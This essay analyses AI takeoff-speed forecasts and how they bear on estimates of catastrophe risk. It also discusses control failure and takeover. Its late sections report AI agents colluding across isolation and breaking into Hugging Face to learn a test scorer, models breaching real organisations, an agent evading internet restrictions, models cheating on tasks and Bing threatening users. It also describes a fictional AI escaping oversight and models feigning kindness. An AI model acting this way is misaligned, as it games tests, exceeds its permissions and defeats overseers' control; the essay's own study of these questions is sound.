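The line on Epoch's index got steeper once and then stayed straight. A discontinuity would put one model far above the line, and an intelligence explosion already under way should keep bending it upwards. The index shows neither so far, which is some evidence for gradual takeoff in the sense of small steps. It isn't strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he expected AI to look ordinary until it crossed a threshold. It also doesn't favour a takeoff that is slow in calendar time. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to a full month of work in a little over a year.

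A mathematician whom Mowshowitz quotes noticed that the olympiad gold also fit METR's trend. Contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, roughly the length of task that the trend implied AI could do by then. Daniel Litt, another mathematician, warned against extrapolating from olympiad problems to research, where he had been working on one problem since 2017. Mowshowitz thought it might get easier to extend the length of task AI can do, since anyone who can work for a million minutes can probably work for a billion.

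Revenue might separate the two views better than benchmarks do. In an online discussion in 2023, Christiano complained that people who expect a fast takeoff don't predict how much AI will earn beforehand, and so never have to change their minds when it earns more. He made up a forecast for them in which AI's yearly revenue before takeoff stops growing somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely to be the last. Revenue had already reached about $1 billion, two steps up, so a third of the forecast had failed and the odds of slow takeoff should rise by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion, two thirds would have failed and the factor would be 3.

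Another participant rejected this forecast. The critic said that a belief in fast takeoff doesn't predict the revenue of today's software, just as the conservation of energy doesn't predict how quickly tritium decays. The critic added that everybody had long known there was a billion dollars' worth of work for AI to do, because translation alone is a $60 billion industry. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must believe in some ceiling on the impact of earlier systems, because they must think those systems won't transform the world. The critic did believe in a ceiling, at roughly the impact of the internet or the printing press, but wasn't sure what that was in dollars.

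In a more recent discussion, somebody estimated that AI companies take in about 0.4 per cent of US output, or roughly $120 billion. Under Christiano's revenue rule, that cuts the odds of a fast takeoff to a third, which lowers his old probability of 30 per cent to about 13. His rule for the olympiad multiplies the odds by 2.3. Applying both rules gives about 25 per cent, close to where he started. In his statement of September 2026, he took a rapid intelligence explosion seriously, which suggests that something else has influenced him more.

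Christiano's output test now points towards a fast takeoff, partly because powerful AI seems closer. If human-level AI arrived in 2030 and quickly led to superintelligence, a slow takeoff would require world output to be already partway through a four-year doubling, and it isn't. One participant in discussions of takeoff speed offered to bet at two to one that Christiano's prediction of a slow takeoff would fail. Another recalled Christiano saying that AGI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff.

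A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* suggests that the biggest question is how large AI revenue gets before AI transforms the world, and guesses that revenue is growing two- to fourfold a year. At those rates, it would grow from $120 billion to $10 trillion in three to six and a half years. Anyone who expects superintelligence sooner than that should expect a fast takeoff by the output test, even if each model is only slightly better than the last.

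Yudkowsky noticed in 2022 that this is hard to bet on. He had first offered Christiano several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right than if he himself was, including a four-year doubling of the economy and $10 trillion spent on training a single model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth before the end of the world. Yudkowsky might win, for example, if the economy grew by 50 per cent in one year after growing by less than 10 per cent the year before. But Christiano admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly collect his winnings until just before the world ended.

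### AI that speeds up AI research

Christiano's 2026 statement is about what happens once AI does the research itself. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, had discussed this question in a talk at Anthropic three years earlier. Davidson (2024), in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, estimated that better software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years. He thought software progress might become ten times faster once AI could do all AI research. It might be held back if good ideas became harder to find, each new model needed training from scratch, or experiments needed too much computing power, but none of these obstacles seemed decisive to him. He asked laboratories to watch for early signs of faster progress by tracking the pace of software improvements, testing AI on difficult research tasks, and measuring how much it helped their own staff.

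In September 2026 Anthropic published figures of this kind, reporting that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and the ratings were made by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic did not find that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In a paper from the same month, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining.

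These findings are compatible. If AI does 20 per cent of research tasks at almost no cost and staff divide their time among the rest, they get through 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as much work. Davidson puts the speed-up at about 1.3 when AI does 20 per cent of the tasks and 1.8 when it does 40 per cent. If leading a piece of work is roughly comparable to taking over a task, though the two aren't the same, 26 per cent should make progress about one and a half times as fast. On the simple formula, a doubling requires AI to do half of the tasks, and a tenfold speed-up requires 90 per cent. Most of the acceleration would come as automation nears completion, so the lack of a doubling so far is weak evidence about what full automation would do.

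Davidson's full model estimates how long takeoff would last. It measures progress in effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Takeoff begins when AI could readily do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value, and ends when it could do all of them. The key parameter is the ratio of the effective compute required to reach the end of takeoff to that required to reach the start. Davidson's best guess for this ratio is 10,000.

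The length of takeoff then depends on how fast effective compute grows. He thinks it will probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and could grow a hundredfold. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take 5.7 years at a constant fivefold rate and two years at a hundredfold rate. In the model, spending and automation make growth accelerate, and in his simulations automation alone shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

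The gap could be much smaller. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and making an AI model three times as large requires about ten times the training compute. If that were the whole gap, compute growth of a hundredfold a year would cross it in six months. The gap could also be larger, because AI may be very good at some tasks long before it can do others. Machines have already automated most of the mental work people did in 1700, when most workers farmed, even though those machines were far from able to do all of it.

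Davidson's probabilities assume that AGI arrives by 2100, and he called them far from robust.

| Takeoff lasts less than | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research only | Whole economy, if AGI needs 100,000 times less training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The middle column is lower because Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do a fifth of all cognitive work, it has already sped up research, so less of the takeoff remains. In the last column, evidence that AGI is easier to build brings its expected date forward and also raises the probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year from 25 to 40 per cent. A takeoff that fast does not require a discontinuity, and Davidson put the probability of one with continuous progress throughout at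 about 15 per cent.

In 2025 the research organisation Forethought studied a narrower case, in which AI has fully automated AI research and improves only software while the supply of chips stays fixed. The key parameter is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If it is above 1, each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last, because better software adds research effort faster than the problems get harder; if it is below 1, progress slows. Forethought's estimate, by Davidson and Eth, was around 1.2, with a range that extends well below 1. At 1.2, each doubling would take about 11 per cent less time than the one before.

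Davidson and Houlden then also accounted for how much AI would speed up research at the start and how far software could improve before reaching physical limits. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress in one. Greenblatt's median estimate of four or five years of progress in one year is between those two amounts.

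### Did the risk estimates follow?

If someone accepted these models and shared Shah's conditional estimates, 70 per cent for a fast takeoff and about 7 per cent for a gradual one, their P(doom) would be 23 per cent with Davidson's main assumptions and 32 per cent with his lower training requirements. This difference overstates the effect of the lower requirements, because Shah gave his 70 per cent for a takeoff lasting a week, not several months. It is harder to tell how people's actual estimates changed.

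Aschenbrenner would be the best test of how much an estimate depends on a fast takeoff if someone put Carlsmith's six questions to him again. In 2021 he put the risk at half a per cent and thought a sudden takeoff from somebody's garage would doom everyone. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* he forecast an intelligence explosion inside large American companies that come under government control. He treated alignment as a solvable problem that could still go badly wrong in such a rush. If this explosion were like the garage takeoff, giving it even a 10 per cent chance would have raised his estimate twentyfold. Because the two scenarios differ, the essay doesn't show how far his estimate moved.

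Lifland's estimate has hardly changed since he reviewed Carlsmith's report, although he has co-written *AI 2027* in that time. He gave between 35 and 40 per cent in the review, and second-hand lists put his estimate at a third or slightly more. Kokotajlo gave 65 per cent in his review, and The New York Times reported his estimate of a loosely similar outcome as 70 per cent in 2024. Both already thought misaligned AI would probably escape correction, so a faster takeoff could not raise their estimates much.

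Carlsmith raised his estimate in May 2022, before ChatGPT and most of the progress described here. In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. That change alone would raise her estimate of the chance that a catastrophe happens by any given year between 2040 and 2050.

A more careful calculation is possible for Christiano, because he said in advance how a gold medal would change his views. In April 2023 he put the probability of AI takeover at 22 per cent. If he still gave a hard takeoff a 30 per cent chance then, his probability of takeover given a hard takeoff can't have been above 73 per cent, because 30 per cent of any higher figure would exceed his total. Raising the probability of a hard takeoff to 50 per cent would therefore bring his total to at most 37 per cent, and it would reach that maximum only if any other takeoff carried no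 risk. If the danger is almost unrelated to speed, as he had said in 2021, his total would stay at about 22 per cent.

His planned change in timelines has a more certain effect. If transformative AI carries a 22 per cent risk whenever it arrives, raising its chance of arriving by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent increases the risk by that date from 5.5 to 8.8 per cent. A reader who saw only the two totals might attribute the increase to a changed view of takeoff, which played no part in it. By 2025 many people had shortened their timelines much more than he had planned to. Mowshowitz remarked after the olympiad that some now gave transformative AI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2029.

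Politics has also changed estimates, sometimes lowering them. For example, the public reaction to GPT-4 reassured some of the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. GPT-4 was also a sign of fast progress, so it could reasonably make some people more worried and others less.

The incidents of 2026 are mostly evidence about alignment and correction. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. None of these incidents required AI to improve suddenly. Anyone who raised their estimate because of them would be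 reacting to what AI systems try to do, and perhaps to how poorly companies contain them.

Whether her estimate rises or falls also depends on what she believed before. Shah expected survivable failures to come first, so the break-ins alone should be little surprise to him. Whether people fix the cause is more informative. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and strengthened its controls. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past the restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed, stopped the run and paused far more of its work. This gives some reason for optimism about correction, since the company caught the failure while it was still small, but also for pessimism, since the earlier repairs had lasted about a month.

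## Whether takeoff views and alignment views can be separated

Most of the calculations so far change a person's probability of a fast takeoff and keep her other estimates fixed. They measure the effect of takeoff speed only if she could change her mind about speed alone. Shah's two estimates have this problem, because a week-long takeoff would have changed his mind about other things too. Many reasons for expecting a fast takeoff are also reasons for thinking that alignment is hard, so a person who gives up one view may have to give up some of the other.

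### One belief behind both views

One such reason is the idea that general intelligence has a simple core. Someone who believes this expects patchy progress until a researcher finds the core, and then very fast progress in every field at once. They also have grounds for pessimism about alignment, because developers will have trained good behaviour into systems that lack the core. A system that has it can work out new things for itself, so it will soon meet options that its training never covered. Its abilities will still work there, because skill at figuring things out is useful everywhere, but nothing guarantees that its trained goals will still mean what the developers intended.

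A hypothetical forecaster shows how much a shared cause can mislead. She thinks it 50 per cent likely that a simple core exists. If it does, she thinks a fast takeoff is 90 per cent likely and catastrophe is also 90 per cent likely. If it doesn't, she puts a fast takeoff at 20 per cent and catastrophe at 10 per cent. In both cases, she thinks the speed of takeoff has no effect on the risk of catastrophe. But her estimate of the risk given a fast takeoff should be 75 per cent, because a fast takeoff would be evidence that the core exists. Given a gradual takeoff, it should be 19 per cent. These estimates look much like Shah's, and a reader could easily but wrongly conclude from them that slowing takeoff down would reduce the risk by more than 50 percentage points.

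The formula for dividing a gap between two people has the same weakness. Suppose two people agree with this forecaster about everything except the core, which one thinks is 90 per cent likely and the other 10 per cent. Their totals are 82 and 18 per cent. The formula attributes 17 points of this 64-point gap to takeoff, although they disagree only about the core and neither thinks speed matters.

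Views about takeoff can also be part of what people mean when they call alignment "hard". *How Hard a Problem Is Alignment?* measures difficulty in person-years of effort, and estimates that alignment needs more than the development of the steam engine but probably less than the Apollo programme. Its author has become less pessimistic over about five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them, and guesses that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done. At the present rate, however, the author doesn't expect the field to finish before superintelligence arrives. Alignment is therefore hard but manageable if difficulty means total effort, but too hard if it means whether the work can be finished in time, and an answer in that second sense already includes a view about timing.

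*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a line from Yudkowsky that has the same ambiguity. On 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke, Yudkowsky called it obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". That could be a judgement about the problem, the time available, the people working on it or the number of attempts they will get. Engineers usually make difficult things work by letting early versions fail, so a problem of ordinary difficulty becomes far harder if the first failure kills everybody. Whether a gradual takeoff would allow more attempts is disputed.

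### Byrnes's single premise

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects language models to fall short of superintelligence and a different kind of AI, which learns the way a human brain does, to replace them. He derives both a very fast takeoff and severe misalignment from this one premise. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, estimates that more than 95 per cent of people who work on AI safety and governance instead expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, gives Byrnes's P(doom) as 90 per cent.

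His evidence that such an AI is possible is the brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units that run more or less the same learning algorithm, and its design has to fit into a rather small genome. So a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence already exists, although nobody yet understands it. Byrnes guesses that once somebody does, a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. His rough forecast in 2025 was that this would probably happen in 5 to 25 years.

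He thinks it would then take 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from a system that looks irrelevant to one that is superintelligent. *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same step. He expects it to take two years at most, and perhaps only a single training run. His reason is that this kind of AI would have to develop language and original thought from scratch, instead of starting by copying human text, and any obstacle that could block superintelligence would probably have blocked that earlier development first. He compares it to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to surpass every human.

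The takeoff Byrnes describes does not need AI to improve AI. In Bostrom's book, the rate of progress is the effort that goes into improving a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. *AI 2027* predicts that improvement will be hard and get harder, but that effort will grow even faster because AIs will do the research. Byrnes thinks improvement will be easy once the right algorithm is known. In his account, the dangerous part of the transition is over by the time AI is good at AI research, and self-improvement only slightly shortens what remains.

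The same premise makes alignment hard. In *Foom & Doom 2*, published on the same day in June 2025, Byrnes argues that the language models of that time produced a particular step of a skilful plan almost entirely because a person would have written something similar. By imitating people, they also picked up human habits, including decent ones. A brain-like AI would take the step because it wanted the result, and its wants would come from reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Such an AI could learn how to get ice cream by watching a man queue for it, but that would not make it want to wait its turn. Its programmers would have to write a reward that made it care about people, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to do that.

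Byrnes says that, in short, he disagrees with most of the field because they expect language models to scale to superintelligence and he doesn't. If so, his views on takeoff and alignment share a source, and his 90 per cent estimate can't be split into a part due to each. The steady rise in Epoch's index doesn't show whether he is right, because he also expected language models to improve. He doubted only that they could ever carry out very large projects without human help.

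### If language models scale after all

His short answer is incomplete, though, because being wrong about language models would not reassure Byrnes. He thinks language models as capable as people would invent brain-like AI, unless they were wiser and better coordinated than humans, which he has no particular reason to expect. He also thinks language models could get that far only by losing what makes them safe now. More of their behaviour would come from reward and less from human text, and they would keep learning while in use, so a system with good intentions today could become a different system next month.

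He divides a language model's behaviour after its first stage of training into three kinds: kindness that lasts, kindness that would turn into betrayal if the chance arose, and everything incoherent or bad-tempered. Training on people's ratings of its answers then removes most of the third kind, but the raters can't tell the first two apart. The next stage rewards success on problems with checkable answers. In his view this favours systems that will do anything to succeed, so false kindness grows at the expense of the real kind. Better training could reduce this effect, but he doesn't know whether it could eliminate it.

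He gives no probability of catastrophe for this case, so it is unclear how much of his disagreement with the optimists comes from his premise about the brain. Suppose he were certain that language models would scale. The premise would explain little of the gap between him and someone whose estimate is 20 per cent if his own estimate then fell from 90 to 80 per cent, but nearly all of it if his estimate fell to 30.

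Others dispute the link between the premise and the speed. In a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt argues that a weak and inefficient version of the new AI will come first, probably in combination with language models. He expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a huge computing cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He also interprets the history of Go differently. He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more computing power. For AI around the level of top human experts, he expects a tenfold increase in computing power to add only about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability, less than it added in Go. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more computing power.

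Byrnes couldn't think of anything that would hold such a system back for long after it became impressive. Greenblatt answers that inefficiency could, because the first systems might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human lifetime of learning, and better algorithms would take time to find. Greenblatt's expectation seems more natural, since the first versions of most technologies are wasteful. Byrnes's best reply is that neuroscientists have already published about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would help researchers improve a working model of it unusually quickly.

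Greenblatt also points out, in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, that capabilities can be continuous while the methods behind them change greatly. His example is the move from MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned games from rewards, to language models. As far as he can tell, this move caused no large break in benchmark scores, yet Byrnes thinks aligning the two is wildly different. So steady progress on a capability index does not guarantee that old alignment methods will keep working, though Greenblatt expects many of them to transfer.

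People who agree about takeoff can also disagree about alignment. Byrnes and Yudkowsky both expect a very sharp takeoff, but Byrnes is less pessimistic about alignment. In Byrnes's reading, Yudkowsky compares training to evolution, which shaped people's drives, and those drives then shaped their behaviour. Byrnes expects programmers to write an AI's basic drives directly, which removes one of the two steps at which things can go wrong.

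### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book led to a more direct argument about whether near-certain doom depends on a fast takeoff. Collier argued in Asterisk that it does. She thinks the book's claim that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning superintelligence holds only if we can't learn much from present systems because they are too different from the dangerous ones. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she expects more than one attempt. MacAskill also criticised the book for relying on a discontinuity, which fits with the 40 per cent upper limit of his example range for the probability of takeover.

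Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. The book's online supplement, which a reader quoted in a discussion of the Asterisk review, similarly says that thresholds "don't matter all that much, in the end". In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, MIRI researcher Max Harms went further and argued that none of the book's main steps requires an intelligence explosion, including the claims that training produces strange goals and that nearly any goal makes power useful. He considers catastrophe the most likely outcome even if capabilities rise relatively slowly.

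Both sides appeal to the story in the middle of the book, about an AI called Sable. Sable hasn't solved its own alignment problem, so it decides against improving itself explosively. It becomes vastly superintelligent only after people have lost control. The story therefore contains a takeover without an intelligence explosion, as Harms says.

In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier cites the story of Sable as evidence for a discontinuity. Engineers leave the AI to think for sixteen hours overnight, and in that time it works out how to improve itself, invents a way of thinking that its overseers can't follow, and finds an escape plan that works. Another commenter replied that Sable depends on three technical advances no bigger than those between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that the story isn't magic, even if it is more abrupt than the most likely future.

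The two sides are partly talking about different things. Sable's rise involves no explosion, but what the AI can do and what it tries to do change suddenly. A story can show only that such a takeover is conceivable, whereas the book's title says that everyone will die. Collier objected mainly to this certainty. She agrees that the risk is unacceptably high, but she thinks we might be fine because progress will be gradual.

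In a later reply, Harms's side conceded that the book doesn't prove certainty, because nobody can know how good alignment methods will be when superintelligence arrives. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the review suggested. Harms's "likeliest outcome" implies a risk above 50 per cent even in a gradual takeoff, if the only alternative is survival. Collier has given no figure, so her estimate could be anywhere below 100 per cent.

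### Does a gradual rise still end in one attempt?

Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid that we detect late and have one chance to deflect. We have learned a lot from earlier space missions, but they don't give us a second chance. Similarly, people can learn something from a weak AI that tries and fails to take over the world, but they get no experience with an AI that could succeed.

He is right on this narrow point. If AI capability rises until some system could take over, there must be a first such system, however gradual the rise. People can repair the damage from a misaligned AI that comes before it, but they may not be able to repair the damage from one that comes after. Gradual progress gives people more practice on weaker systems, but no second attempt at aligning the first one that could take over.

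Collier's better objection is that there may be no fixed level of intelligence at which an AI could take over, because its ability to do so also depends on the world around it. She thinks AI could exceed human experts across a wide range of abilities and still fail, for instance because its biological weapons need slow laboratory experiments, or because people with other AI systems resist. If defences improve as quickly as AI does, the first irreversible failure could come much later, or never.

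That possibility depends on the size of the steps. Even if he is wrong and five years of mediocre human-level AI come before superintelligence, Byrnes thinks the superintelligence would still outbid or crush everything that came before it, because it could exploit opportunities that weaker systems couldn't. He doesn't think dividing the rise into three or five steps would help, since at least one step would still be large enough to give some AI a decisive strategic advantage. He accepts that a gradual enough rise would change this, but finds such a rise implausible. So he and Collier disagree about takeoff even when both imagine one that lasts for years.

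Another participant in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED* thought people would eventually lose their role in any gradual chain where they control AI systems that control stronger ones. Something similar happened in chess, where teams of a human and a computer once beat computers alone, but now the human only adds mistakes. If this is right, even a very slow takeoff reaches a point where people lose control, and humanity's survival depends on whether the systems in charge by then are aligned.

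### Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

How dangerous the first irreversible moment is depends on how similar the last safe system is to the first dangerous one, because lessons from the safe system are more likely to carry over if the two are alike. A gradual takeoff makes their abilities similar, but not necessarily their behaviour. Yudkowsky argued this in 2021 with the example of an AI that becomes able to hide everything it does. Harms thinks the first dangerous system might also be the first to put much effort into scheming, though he regards this as a hard call and doesn't rest his argument on it. He considers present safety research useful but insufficient.

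A commenter in the same thread gives an example of how supervision could fail without a large jump in capability. An overseer with no sense of humour can supervise an AI that always means what it says. If the AI starts using sarcasm, the same words no longer mean the same thing, and the overseer may not notice.

Collier replies to the book's defenders that if Sable's abilities are only stronger versions of what earlier models did, then studying how those models failed ought to help contain it. The record she and others discuss in the thread is mixed. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened and harassed users in 2023, and such open hostility later became very rare. But developers knew before release that models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on tasks, and couldn't fix this in time. The problem had eased somewhat by late 2025. This history supports Collier's view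 that people learn from failures, but also Harms's view that they may learn too late, since late fixes are good enough only while failures are survivable.

To see why this question matters, suppose two people agree on which system will be the first that could take over. They also agree that it has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if lessons from earlier systems carry over, and a 95 per cent chance if they don't.

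| | Chance that lessons carry over in a gradual takeoff | Risk if gradual | Chance that they carry over in a very fast takeoff | Risk if very fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 90% | 18.5% | 5% | 91% |
| Pessimist | 20% | 78% | 5% | 91% |

The optimist thinks a gradual takeoff removes 72 points of risk, and the pessimist thinks it removes 13. They agree on how dangerous a very fast takeoff would be, so the difference comes entirely from one belief about alignment. Someone who asked them only how much takeoff speed matters might mistake this for a disagreement about speed.

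### How slowly AI will change the world

Some people nonetheless think the argument is mostly about takeoff speed. In the exchange *The only thing which actually matters here is foom vs no foom*, one participant agrees that most of their arguments don't work in a world with a sudden takeoff, but is still confused about what such a world would look like.

Many people outside the field care most about how slowly AI will spread through ordinary life, and Byrnes contrasts three views on this. Economists who see AI as a normal technology expect people to do a lot of research to fit it to each new task, such as industrial design. People who expect language models to become superintelligent think AI will do this research instead. Byrnes thinks nobody will need to do this research, because a sufficiently general AI could learn the job itself, much as a person learns to use an unfamiliar remote-controlled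 robot in a few hours.

Someone who accepts the economists' answer can put the near-term risk close to zero without any opinion on alignment, because on that view no system will be able to take over for decades. The 2023 sceptics, whose median date for AI displacing humans was 2450, are probably in this position. Their disagreement with people who worry about the next ten years may well be mostly about pace. Pace accounts for less of the disagreement between Byrnes and Greenblatt, or between Harms and Collier, who all take seriously the possibility of AI that far exceeds people.

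Slow visible change is also less reassuring than it seems. Byrnes expects superintelligence to appear in a world not wildly different from today's, because its immediate predecessors will be too unimpressive for anyone to deploy. If alignment is hard, that might slow the change, since companies are reluctant to give important work to systems they can't trust. The shared cause would then work in the opposite direction, because the difficulty of alignment would make AI both slower to spread and more dangerous once it spread.

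### Numbers that would separate the two views

In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky complained that people have different ideas about why humanity would survive, and each wants a different point addressed first. A single P(doom) doesn't show which idea a person holds. Even separate estimates for fast and slow takeoff can't show whether speed causes danger or is only a sign of it.

One remedy is to ask forecasters how high the risk would be if a treaty that everyone obeyed stretched the passage from human-level AI to far beyond it over twenty years. The forecaster who is unsure about a simple core should answer 50 per cent, her original total, because the treaty is not evidence about whether the core exists. If she instead learned that the passage would take twenty years without any treaty, she should answer 19 per cent. The 31-point difference measures how much of her apparent concern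 about speed is really about something else. Someone who fears speed itself should give similar answers to both questions.

Byrnes and his critics would also need to estimate the probability of catastrophe from brain-like AI and from language models, each under both a sudden and a gradual takeoff. Byrnes has said that he would still be worried if brain-like AI arrived in several steps or if language models scaled, but he has not given an estimate for either case. Greenblatt and Collier could add the probability that methods that work on the last AI unable to take over will also work on the first AI able to do so.

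The most revealing answer might be a set of estimates of the risk if takeoff were fixed at a week, a year, ten years and fifty years. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, the most pessimistic people in this dispute, believe that a more knowledgeable and more serious civilisation could build superintelligence safely, according to the reply under *Contra Collier on IABIED* that conceded the point about certainty. Their estimates should therefore fall from near 100 per cent at some point, if people used the time well. Shah's would presumably have fallen steeply somewhere between a week and a few years. Two people could agree about a week and about fifty years and still be 60 points apart at ten. Because both would be assuming the same takeoff length, that gap could only come from their views on alignment and on how well people would use the time.
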